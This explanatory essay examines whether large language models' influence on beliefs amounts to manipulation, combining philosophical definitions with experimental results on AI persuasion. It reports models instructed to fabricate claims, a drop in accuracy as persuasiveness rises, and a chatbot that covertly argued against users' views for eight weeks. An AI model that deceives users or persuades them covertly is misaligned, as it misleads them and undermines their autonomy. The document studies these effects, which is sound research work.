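# Whether the influence of large language models on human beliefs is manipulation

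## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Large language models (LLMs) are the AI models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. Some of them discuss politics with chatbots, and controlled experiments show that such conversations change what people believe. Philosophers, lawmakers and AI companies give different answers about whether this change amounts to manipulation, in large part because they mean different things by the word.

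Suppose a man opposes new nuclear power stations, rating his support for them at 35 on a scale from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly in favour). He asks a chatbot about them, exchanges a few messages with it over ten minutes, and then rates his support at 45.

We can't tell from that story whether the chatbot manipulated him. The replies may have given accurate figures on waste storage that he had never seen, or two of the figures may have been made up. An energy company may have set up the chatbot to promote nuclear power without telling its users, or nobody may have set it up to promote anything. The replies may have hinted that people who care about their grandchildren disagree with him. Or he may have been in a different mood when he gave the second rating. The ten-point change is consistent with all of these possibilities, and most people would want to know which were true before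 calling it manipulation.

### Where a chatbot's replies come from

An LLM is a large network of adjustable numbers, called weights, that takes in text and produces more text. Bengio and colleagues describe how developers build one. In pre-training, they run an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, through the network, and an algorithm corrects the weights when the output is wrong. In post-training, they train the model further on chosen examples and reward the outputs that human raters prefer. The finished product adds a chat interface, often with web access and filters. It usually also has a system prompt, standing instructions in ordinary language that the operator (the company running the chatbot) places before every conversation and that users normally don't see.

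Choices at each of these stages affect the reply, and some affect how much it changes people's opinions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had nearly 77,000 British adults talk with LLMs under eight sets of instructions. When the instructions called for facts and evidence, one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o produced more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, against fewer than ten under the others. Across all the models, those instructions moved opinion by 10.6 points on average, while simply telling the models to "be as persuasive as you can" moved it by 8.3. Post-training mattered too, as two releases of GPT-4o of roughly equal size but with different post-training differed by about 3.5 points in their effect. So a question about what "the LLM" does to people's beliefs needs to specify which version it is and who wrote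 its instructions.

The operator does not have to ask for persuasion either. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans talked with six popular models, and most participants discussed policy proposals. The researchers gave the models only minimal instructions to act as discussion partners, and participants' opinions still shifted.

### Words for influence

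Influence is any effect that one party has on what another believes, wants, feels or does. It is the broadest term and implies no praise or blame. It can also be unintentional, as when a colleague who cycles to work gets others thinking about bicycles without meaning to. Persuasion is influence that aims to change someone's beliefs or behaviour, whether fairly or unfairly. A friend who repeatedly praises a walking holiday because he wants company is persuading, whether or not he describes the hills truthfully.

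Rational persuasion offers the other person honest reasons and evidence to weigh. Todd (2013), in the encyclopedia entry *Manipulation*, gives the example of a charity worker who asks a woman for a donation by pointing to her moral reasons to help people in need. Todd compares this with a robber's demand, "your money or your life", which is coercion, the use of a threat or force so strong that one could not reasonably expect anyone to refuse. Both the charity worker and the robber openly seek the woman's money.

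Deception means deliberately causing someone to hold a false belief. It overlaps with manipulation, but an act may be one without being the other. Todd borrows a case from the philosopher Joel Rudinow, in which a man at a fork in the road sends drivers bound for Pinsk to Minsk. The man deceives them, but Todd thinks he doesn't manipulate them. Rudinow's reason was that the man exploits a goal the drivers already have rather than giving them a new one. Todd is not convinced by this reason. If the man instead invented an accident that had closed the Pinsk road, so that the drivers decided to go to Minsk, he would have changed their goal by lying, yet on finding out they would probably still feel duped rather than manipulated. Todd suspects that the trick is too crude to count as manipulation, since it relies on our general trust in what others tell us and needs no special knowledge of the target.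 If he is right, a chatbot whose operator had it give the same false figure to everyone who asked would be an instrument of deception but not of manipulation, though some philosophers would disagree.

Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler's term "nudge" means a subtle, non-coercive influence that someone deliberately introduces into a decision to get people to choose better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) gives the examples of a cafeteria manager who puts healthier food at eye level and a surgeon who describes an operation as having a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% fatality rate. The two figures are equivalent, but some evidence suggests that patients choose the operation more often when they hear the survival rate.

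Whether nudges are manipulative is still disputed. Their defenders point out that some influence is unavoidable, since something has to sit at eye level and the surgeon has to mention one figure first. The entry responds by comparing this to a crowded subway car, where passengers unavoidably bump into one another, but that does not excuse a man who uses the crush to shove a rival for a job out of the closing door. A chatbot's operator is in something like the surgeon's position with nearly every answer, because some consideration has to come first.

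Manipulation is usually defined as influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion, and that people generally find objectionable. This definition can only be provisional. Todd mentions a man who wears cologne on a date. He hopes to attract his date without giving reasons or making threats, yet few people would call this manipulation, perhaps because anyone who agrees to a date knows that such things go on. Without the word "objectionable", the definition would include him, but the word does not explain what is objectionable about the cases that remain.

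### What people call manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy starts with an example in which Irving wants Tonya to do one thing and she plans to do another. His reasons have failed to persuade her, and he is unwilling to use force. The entry lists ten tactics he could still use. He can charm her into wanting to please him. He can exaggerate the advantages of his option, or make her feel guilty for preferring hers (a guilt trip). He can stir up an emotion that makes his option look better than it is, or focus her attention on something she fears about her own plan and make the fear worse. He can persuade her that her friends will scorn her (peer pressure), or make her feel bad about herself and present his option as a way to feel better (negging). He can nag her. He can make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his (gaslighting). He can let her know that he will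 sulk or end the friendship if she refuses (emotional blackmail).

These tactics have little in common. Exaggeration gives Tonya a false picture of her options. Nagging need not involve any false statements, and she will almost certainly notice it. Gaslighting may damage her confidence in her ability to judge her options without misrepresenting them. Emotional blackmail actually changes the consequences she will face for her choice, while being charmed may be pleasant. A definition based on any one of these tactics tends to fit some of the others badly. The entry also concedes that people will disagree about particular items and that the details matter. If Tonya plans something seriously immoral, for example, making her feel guilty about it may not be manipulation.

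### Two questions under one word

The entry's identification question is which of Irving's tactics are manipulation. Its evaluation question is when and why manipulation is wrong.

A yes to the identification question does not settle whether the influence is wrong, even though the word "manipulation" sounds like an accusation. In the entry's counterexample, Tonya is a captured terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city, and Irving is an interrogator who manipulates her into revealing where it is. His behaviour seems clearly manipulative but also justified. Similarly, if a chatbot's replies played on a user's fear until he called an ambulance for his chest pains, some people would call it manipulation, but few would object.

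One could try to keep the link by defining manipulation as wrongful influence, in which case the interrogator does not manipulate anyone. The philosopher Allen Wood objects to such definitions because he thinks moral argument should point to facts about a situation that give us reasons to condemn it. If we have to decide that an influence is wrong before calling it manipulation, then calling it manipulation gives us no reason to think it wrong.

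The opposite mistake is to define manipulation as all influence besides rational persuasion and coercion, and then to forbid it without exception, which would forbid using the cologne. Answering no to the identification question doesn't settle much either, since the man at the fork in the road wrongs the drivers whether or not he manipulates them.

### How researchers measure a belief shift

Researchers compare groups because one man's move from 35 to 45 is weak evidence. People often answer the same question differently ten minutes apart. In the experiment by Hewitt and colleagues, individual ratings on US political issues moved by an average of 0.94 on a 0–10 scale, counting moves in both directions, and some of that must be inconsistency.

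*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) uses a now fairly standard procedure. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy stance from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigned them to a conversation with a persuader (an AI or a human) or a chat with ChatGPT about a neutral topic. Afterwards, everyone rated the stance again. The belief shift is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, usually adjusted for their initial ratings.

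Random assignment matters because people who choose to discuss nuclear power with a chatbot may already be changing their minds. The neutral chat, known as the control condition, accounts for changes that would have happened anyway. Hewitt and colleagues had their control group talk about travel. Half of the study's topics concerned chatbots themselves, so merely using one might have changed people's views.

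Suppose 1,000 people take part, half in each group:

| Group | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation about nuclear power | 40 | 53 |
| Neutral chat | 40 | 42 |

The first group rose by 13, but the control group rose by 2 without any persuasion, so the belief shift is 53 − 42 = 11 percentage points. A percentage point here is one step on the 100-point scale. An 11-point shift does not mean that 11% of people changed sides, because the average would be the same if everyone moved by 11 points or if one person in five moved by 55 and the rest did not move.

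Some studies instead report the shift in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely answers scatter around their average. If it is 25 points here, the 11-point shift is 11 ÷ 25 = 0.44 standard deviations. On a 0–10 scale, the same result would be a shift of 1.1 with a standard deviation of 2.5, again 0.44, so this unit allows rough comparison between studies that used different scales.

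AI conversations produced a shift of about 13 points in the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, so ten points is realistic, at least for a model instructed to persuade.

The figure does not show how the belief changed. In one arm of their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues told a Llama model (Meta's open model family) to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims was 2.5 points higher than when the same model had the ordinary facts-and-evidence instructions, but its effect on opinion did not change detectably. This is a mild test because accuracy differed so little, but nobody could tell from the belief shifts which participants had talked with the model told to fabricate. Asking the participants may not help much either. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05, where 1 would be a perfect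 match) with people's sense that their partner had lied or invented things.

It is easy to mistake influence for manipulation. Bengio and colleagues tabulate seven experiments as estimates of models' "manipulation capabilities". One of these is a conversation that reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 points, which they describe in a note as arguably beneficial persuasion. The experiments measured influence, and their results do not justify calling it manipulation. Hewitt and colleagues are more careful, pointing out that a user who changes his mind because an LLM has explained the details of a complex policy may be better off.

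To get from a belief shift to a finding of manipulation, then, one has to add something about how the shift came about. Philosophers have proposed four marks to look for:

- Hiddenness: the target is not aware of the influence and could not easily become aware of it.
- Faulty reasons: the influence works by leading the target into a false belief, an unfitting emotion or a bad reason.
- Pressure: the influencer makes refusal costly, through guilt or disapproval for example, without going as far as coercion.
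- Intention: the influencer means to lead the target astray, or at least to get their way regardless of how.

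## How far conversations with LLMs change beliefs

An accusation of mass manipulation assumes a large influence, so the size of the belief shifts matters under any definition of manipulation. Most of the evidence comes from survey experiments in which researchers pay people to talk with a model instructed to argue for one side. These conversations have moved average opinion by 2 to about 13 points on a 100-point scale. By contrast, Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found that a chatbot arguing covertly during people's everyday conversations hardly changed their views.

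### Policies and candidates

The *Levers* experiments are the largest of these studies. Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 British political issues between December 2024 and May 2025. The conversations averaged nine minutes and seven turns (a turn is one message and its reply). Participants had to stay for only two turns to be paid, so most apparently found the conversation worth continuing. Their views shifted by 9.4 points on average, and by 15.2 points among those who initially disagreed with the stance the model argued for.

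Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message by the same model instead of talking with it. Conversation moved opinion further than the message did, by 2.94 points (41%) for GPT-4o and 3.60 points (52%) for GPT-4.5. These figures imply that the messages alone moved opinion by about 7 points, roughly two-thirds of the effect of conversation. Anyone who argues that the back-and-forth is what makes chatbots manipulative has to explain why a short message produces so much of the effect without it.

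Opinions about well-known politicians moved less. Before the 2024 US presidential election, Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,000 Americans talk for about six minutes with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (*Nature*, 2025). The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, according to *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, a summary from the American think tank AEI. The pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters a little over 2 points towards Trump, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs?* Both shifts are small, but 3.9 points is about four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns.

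When Lin's team repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, the shift was about 10 points. David Rand, a senior author, told the news agency AFP that roughly one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland switched their voting intention, compared with about one in 25 in the United States. One plausible reason for the difference is that few Americans had much left to learn about Donald Trump. Rand added that voting intentions are not the same as votes (AFP report in Vanguard, *AI chatbots can influence voters*, 2025). Outside experts also noted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote* that the findings are limited because the participants had volunteered and knew they were in an experiment with a chatbot.

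### What makes a model more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalising a model's arguments made them more persuasive by 0.43 points on average, and no method they tried added more than 1 point. In the simplest method, they gave the model the participant's initial rating and a written explanation of it. In more elaborate versions, they trained models on that material and nine further facts about each participant, such as age, ideology and party. The small effects are evidence against the common worry that a model could use what it knows about someone to find the argument that works on that person in particular. They don't rule it out, because a chatbot with months of someone's conversations in memory has far more information about that person than these models had.

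Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, by 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in the computation used to train them. Training aimed directly at persuasion could have a larger effect. The researchers used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a version of GPT-4o to predict, from the conversation so far, how much the participant's opinion would move. At every turn, the persuading model then wrote at least twelve candidate replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised a small Llama model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, level with or ahead of the August 2024 release of GPT-4o. The same method added only 0.63 points on average to commercial models, which developers had already trained extensively. The Llama result matters more for policy because the model is small and anyone can download it and run it without going through a company.

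The best predictor of persuasion was the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation. People moved about 0.30 points further for each extra claim, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in effect between the experimental conditions. This is a correlation, and the conditions that produced more claims may have differed in other ways. Lin's team tested this more directly by telling some chatbots not to use facts, and those chatbots were far less persuasive. Rand told AFP that this goes against a dominant view in political psychology that people ignore facts that clash with their party loyalties.

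If LLMs change people's beliefs by giving them facts, much of their influence looks like rational persuasion, though whether it is depends partly on whether those facts are true.

### Accuracy falls as persuasiveness rises

Most of the claims in the conversations were accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues had an LLM with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 of them on a scale from 0 to 100, and it rated 81% above the midpoint. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a subset of the claims (a correlation of 0.84).

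Inaccurate claims were more common where the models were more persuasive. The March 2025 release of GPT-4o was most persuasive when instructed to use facts and evidence, but only 62% of its claims were accurate under those instructions, compared with 78% under others. This release was also more persuasive than the August 2024 one, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. For the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training, the estimated shift was 15.9 points, and nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16% across all conditions.

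The evidence mostly suggests that the falsehoods are not what persuades people. Besides the null result for the model told to fabricate, the researchers found no sign that inaccurate claims added anything once they held the total number of claims constant. The errors look more like a by-product of telling a model to supply a great many facts, some of which turn out to be wrong. Accuracy can also change without a matching change in persuasiveness. Training the Llama models to imitate successful persuasive conversations raised their accuracy by nearly 5 points and left their persuasiveness about the same.

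The cause of the errors makes little difference to the user. In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were associated with a feeling of having learned a lot just as strongly as accurate ones were. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that models could substantially raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it, so people can't be relied on to end up with accurate beliefs. Rand told AFP that the chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, which he attributed to the internet material the models had learned from.

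### Contests with expert persuaders

A shift of 13 points is easier to judge when compared with what skilled people achieve in the same chat window. Hackenburg and colleagues made this comparison in three experiments on British policy issues. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, and the top four persuaders in each group of experts won prizes of £250 to £1,000.

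| Persuader | Preparation | Belief shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Issues seven days ahead | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | Three hours of live practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | About eight further hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
| AI | Instructions to provide information | About 13 |

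The coaching tool let debaters talk with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages with about 50% more claims, but the gain in persuasion was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers also estimated each persuader's effect separately, in case the averages hid a few gifted individuals, and none of the 318 estimates was higher than the AI's.

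The reason seems to be speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match the debaters, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of about 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (the estimated difference was 0.0 points, give or take 1.7). Participants also rated its arguments weaker and felt they had learned less, by about 12 points on each 100-point scale. They felt less understood too, by about 7 points, so the slower AI differed from the fast one in more than the amount of information it gave.

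This is better evidence than the correlations in the *Levers* experiments that volume matters, because here the researchers changed the volume themselves. But the data don't show why volume works. Each claim might add a little weight, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a given reader finds convincing. People might also take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing any of them. The explanation matters for whether the influence is manipulation, because a reader who finds a convincing argument in a long list has responded to a reason, but a reader swayed by the list's length may not have.

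The experiments also do not establish that the AI is a better persuader in general. They took place entirely in text between strangers, where fast writing is an advantage, and they do not show how a model would compare with a friend or a canvasser on a doorstep.

### How long the shifts last

In the *Levers* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained a month later. Rand's figure for Britain in the AFP report is somewhat higher, about half. He gave one-third for the American voters in Lin's experiment.

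The longest follow-up so far comes from the contests with expert persuaders. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,782 of the participants rate the same policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these participants, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

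Some sceptics suspect that participants in these experiments tell researchers what they want to hear. That is unlikely to be the full explanation for an effect still detectable after months, since participants have little reason to stay polite for that long. But the remaining effect of 2 points is much smaller than the headline figure. Within a year of a single conversation with a chatbot, most people appear to believe roughly what they would have believed anyway. This doesn't show whether ten conversations spread over that year would sustain the shift, which matters more for people who use chatbots daily.

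### From opinions to actions

A belief shift may matter little if nobody acts on it. In a further experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after talking with an AI or a human canvasser. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. When the researchers gave participants another chance to donate about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect an effect of either.

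*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. A model tried to persuade each participant to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To count as having signed, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition. Conversations with the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

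The researchers also asked whether the versions of the AI that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures, and found no evidence that they did. The correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions. In the other experiment, it was 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. Neither differs reliably from zero, but with so few data points, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate correlation. For 15 data points and an estimate of 0.05, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.5. The strategies also differed little in their effect on signing (from 16.2 to 23.7 points), which makes a correlation harder to detect.

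Instructing the model to give facts about the issue was among the best of the eight strategies at changing opinions, but the worst at getting people to sign the petition. Asking people to plan when and how they would act was more effective at this, as was getting them to agree to small steps first. The most effective strategy let the model use any mix of the techniques. Opinions moved mainly among people who had not already supported the petition, while most signatures came from people who had.

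So a model can get people to do things without changing what they think, and studies that measure only belief shifts will not detect that influence. The techniques that worked best for changing what people did also look less like offering evidence than those that worked best for changing opinions. Still, signing a petition and giving away part of an unexpected pound are easy, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to more demanding behaviour such as getting vaccinated.

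### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

All of these experiments put participants in conversations with a fairly obvious purpose. Jacob Teeny, a psychologist of persuasion at Northwestern University, points out in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that chatbot persuasion may be harder to spot outside experiments. In his example, someone asks about dinner and the chatbot mentions that the dish is Kamala Harris's favourite.

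Kalla tested something close to this. He preregistered the experiment, meaning that he recorded the design in advance, and randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups, or arms:

- One group used a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a particular economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot argued against the participant's existing view of it, without announcing that it was doing so.
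- Another group used the same kind of chatbot without the modification.
- The remaining group used the unmodified chatbot and then had one overtly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single overt conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. If the standard deviation were 25 points on a 100-point scale, these shifts would be about 1 point and about 9 points. Kalla also converts them to a yes-or-no question about the policy, where they correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points, meaning that 1 and 21 people in a hundred would give a different answer.

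The overt conversation makes the small stealth result much more informative. If Kalla had run only the stealth chatbot, the small effect could have been due to stubborn participants, a weak model or a topic on which people don't change their minds. But one open conversation moved people from the same pool about as much as one would expect from the survey experiments. Chance is also unlikely to explain the gap. If the three groups were about equal in size, the margin of error on the stealth estimate is at most roughly 0.09 standard deviations, so the true effect could be zero or around 0.12, but it could hardly be 0.36.

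Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger chatbots pose to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an overtly persuasive conversation, whereas a researcher who pays them can come close. In ordinary use, an operator who wants to push a policy has to wait for the subject to arise and then make the case inside a conversation about something else.

The argument is good for operators' covert campaigns but weaker for people who start political conversations themselves. A voter who asks a chatbot whether to support a tax proposal has voluntarily entered something like the overt condition. How much survey experiments overstate the risk therefore depends on how often people start such conversations and whether the model they ask has been set up to take a side.

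The study tested only one chatbot on one policy for eight weeks. An operator who could push a whole outlook instead of a single policy would have many more opportunities to influence users. Timing may also explain part of the gap. The overt conversation came after the period of ordinary use, while any effect the stealth chatbot had in the early weeks had time to fade. Follow-ups to other experiments suggest that more than half of an effect can fade within a month.

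The study also had no group without a chatbot, so the comparison shows what stealth instructions added to eight weeks of chatbot use but not how the use itself affected people's opinions. The chatbot use alone may have changed them, since opinions shifted in *DeliberationBench* without any instruction to persuade.

The stealth chatbot had almost no effect, although it comes closest to what people usually mean when they worry about AI manipulation. The large effects come from persuasion that its targets could see.

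### Outside the experiments

Researchers have documented large shifts in belief when they assign people to persuasive conversations with LLMs, but they have not documented comparable shifts in ordinary use. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) finds this lack of evidence puzzling, since every political campaign and intelligence agency now has access to models that out-argue champion debaters. He argues that if this ability carried over outside experiments, its effects should be visible by now, and he finds no evidence of them.

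If a chatbot moved a national vote by half a point, the effect would be very difficult to detect among everything else that moves votes, and campaigns have only begun to use the technology. The absence of evidence for such effects is therefore weaker evidence against them than it may seem. But there is reason to expect the effects to be small so far. As Simon (2026) also stresses in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, being able to persuade people is different from influencing them in the real world. Someone first has to get them into the conversation. The *Levers* conversations lasted nine minutes on average and those with the expert persuaders' AI rival about fourteen, but the participants in both were paid.

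Early figures from the 2026 US midterm campaigns suggest that few texts from AI agents lead to conversations. A partner at Vector Political, a Democratic firm that trains AI agents to text voters, told CBS News for *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* that the firm had sent over 3 million messages, which had led to more than 35,000 conversations, or a little over one per hundred messages. Even if each conversation moved a voter by 13 points, as in the best experiments, the average shift per message sent would be about 0.15 points. Nobody has yet published a measurement of how far these conversations move voters.

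## Influence that people do not notice

Most people would sooner call Kalla's stealth chatbot manipulative than the openly persuasive one, even though the stealth chatbot had a much smaller effect. This is probably because its users didn't know about its instructions. Some philosophers define manipulation by this kind of ignorance. Their view is one version of a more general idea, that a manipulator gets around a person's reason instead of appealing to it.

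### Getting around a person's reason

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the idea with subliminal advertising. Suppose an advertiser could flash "Drink Coke" on a screen too briefly for anyone to see, and viewers then bought Coke without considering whether they wanted it. Such methods almost certainly don't work as well as people imagine, but if they did, they would clearly be manipulation.

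If manipulation has to bypass deliberation as completely as this, very little counts as manipulation. None of Irving's ten tactics would qualify, because Tonya still thinks about what to do when he exaggerates or makes her feel guilty. Chatbot replies wouldn't qualify either, since they affect only people who read and understand them.

A looser definition counts any non-rational influence on deliberation as manipulation, and this covers too much. Graphic pictures of smoking's effects on the body can put people off cigarettes without giving them any new information. An applicant who dresses up for an interview gives the employer hardly any evidence of what she is like on other days. Few people would call either manipulation. One could reply that disgust at a diseased lung is rational. But then we need to know which emotional appeals are rational, and that is close to what the definition was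 supposed to explain.

It also seems possible to manipulate people by engaging their reason. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, discuss a case from the philosopher Moti Gorin in which a politician finds that her voters care deeply about the environment. She gives them good arguments for protecting it, and they elect her, but she doesn't care about it at all. The voters have reasoned well, so if she has manipulated them, it may be because she hid her motive for making the arguments.

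### Influence hidden from its target

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as influencing someone's decision-making intentionally and covertly, by targeting and exploiting vulnerabilities in how that person decides. Covertness is central to this definition. An influence is covert if its target is not consciously aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. Failing to notice an influence is therefore not enough to make it covert. For example, a customer who has never wondered why a shop assistant is so friendly could easily work out the reason.

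The argument for this definition starts from the contrast with the robber and the charity worker, who both act openly. A woman who knows someone is trying to influence her can take that into account, perhaps by discounting what he says, and can later explain her decision to herself. Hidden influence deprives her of this, which is why people who discover it feel played. Susser and colleagues conclude that manipulation always harms autonomy, the capacity to decide for reasons one recognises as one's own. Michael Klenk and Jeff Hancock reply in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that someone can be fully autonomous and still be manipulated, so anyone who claims a loss of autonomy needs evidence for it.

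Earlier writers proposed similar ideas. In 1981, the political theorist Alan Ware described manipulation as influence whose target does not know or understand how it affects her. In 2005, Alan Strudler proposed that someone manipulates a person if they change the person's behaviour through a chain of events that works "only because the person is unaware of that chain". He did not claim that all manipulation works this way.

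Susser and colleagues count deception as a kind of manipulation. If a man gets his partner to clean the house by falsely telling her that her mother is coming to visit, he has influenced her covertly by giving her a false belief. On this account, the man who sends drivers to Minsk would be manipulating them, contrary to Todd's view, and so would an operator who has a chatbot give everyone the same invented figure.

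An influence can also be covert when its message is true and visible. Susser and colleagues see little wrong with a doctor's advertisement on a health website, where people are looking for doctors. But an advertising system could show a psychiatrist's advertisement with the same wording only to people it flags as possibly depressed, at the times of day when they are likely to feel worst. Those people can't see why the advertisement has reached them at that moment.

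### Hiding the aim instead

Peer pressure, nagging and guilt trips are difficult for this account because their targets usually notice them. Some philosophers have responded that only the influencer's aim has to be hidden. Radim Belohrad holds that manipulators always present intentions that differ from their real ones. Gregory Whitfield holds that manipulators use methods that obscure their intentions and let them deny having those intentions.

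This variant explains the case of Gorin's politician, who argued openly but hid his motive. It also fits chatbots better than the original account does, because users can see the arguments that influence them but usually can't see the operator's instructions. If an energy company secretly sets up a chatbot to promote nuclear power, a man who asks it about power stations can see that its arguments are affecting him, but he is wrong about whose purposes they serve. He might have checked the arguments more carefully if he had known.

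Whitfield's condition requires only that the manipulator could plausibly deny the intention, but it still does not account for nagging. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a teenager who nags for a new phone does not hide the wish for one, and that adolescents who press a friend to smoke are equally open about their aim. The teenager couldn't plausibly deny wanting the phone and has no reason to.

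### Open pressure and harmless secrets

Susser and colleagues, who defend the hidden-influence account, suspect that an obvious guilt trip is usually a covert one that has failed, and they regard the attempt to hide the influence as essential to manipulation. A mother who remarks lightly that she'll be fine on her own at Christmas may well hope her son won't notice that she is trying to make him feel guilty. But many guilt trips don't depend on going unnoticed. The philosopher Anne Barnhill objects, as Jongepier and Klenk report, that we can see that someone is making us feel guilty and still feel guilty and act on it.

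Another reply is that open pressure is coercion. This stretches the word too far, since parents who are nagged to buy a phone often refuse. The more consistent response would be to deny that nagging is manipulation and find some other fault with it. But many ordinary complaints would then be mistaken. Jongepier and Klenk mention the camping advertisements that someone keeps seeing online after he has watched an outdoor documentary. People who complain that these are manipulative have noticed them.

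One reply in Jongepier and Klenk distinguishes knowing about an influence from having it in mind. Someone may know that a company designed its social media feed to hold his attention, but not think of this while he scrolls. If that is right, an influence could be hidden from people who would describe it correctly if asked. Reminding them of it should then weaken it, which researchers can test.

The opposite difficulty is that much hidden influence is harmless. A teacher may begin with easy problems so that her pupils feel confident when the hard ones come, and few of them will notice why they feel that way. Susser and colleagues can exclude influence that nobody intends, such as that of the colleague who cycles to work, but the teacher intends hers. What her pupils notice does not determine whether she is exploiting their insecurity or helping them overcome it. Susser and colleagues could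 call this manipulation for a good cause. They think such manipulation is sometimes justified but always does some harm to the target's decision-making, and it is hard to see what harm the easy problems do.

Cass Sunstein also asks how much people have to know before an influence stops being hidden. The three philosophers have answered elsewhere that a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets doesn't have to explain the psychology that makes them effective, because smokers can easily guess why the pictures are there and roughly how they work. But the influence would be hidden if the alcohol industry had bribed officials to introduce the pictures so that smokers would take up drinking instead.

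### Telling people about the influence

Strudler's condition suggests an experiment. If an influence works only because people are unaware of it, it should stop working once they are told about it. A chatbot's user may not know that the source is an AI, that someone has given it an aim, or how it pursues that aim. For example, the man asking about nuclear power knows he is using a chatbot, but not that an energy company has instructed it.

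The experiment measures how much an influence depends on people not knowing about it. This is what matters on the hidden-influence account, but other accounts may need different evidence. An influence that weakens when disclosed may still have been honest, because people also discount sound arguments when they learn that the speaker has an interest. Barnhill's example of guilt trips shows that an influence can seem manipulative even if it still works after disclosure.

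*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), published in PNAS Nexus in February 2026, tested whether people are less persuaded by a message when they are told that an AI wrote it. In the study, 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student-athletes. Some saw a label saying that an expert AI model had written the message, some saw one saying that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label. About 95% of the AI group and 89% of the human group believed the label.

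Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points after the message, and the labels made no detectable difference. The estimated gap between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. At the unfavorable end of that interval, the AI label removed less than a fifth of the effect. Support may have risen slightly less with the AI label than with the human label, but that gap (1.04 points) was also indistinguishable from zero. Older participants did respond less to messages labeled as AI-written than to those labeled as human-written. The researchers chose topics on which few people have firm views, so that any effect of the labels would be as easy as possible to detect.

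The source mattered more in other experiments. In two experiments reported in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review of research on health information, describes a study in which 554 people discussed Covid-19 conspiracy theories with an LLM. Their belief in the theories fell, and it fell further when they thought they were talking with a human.

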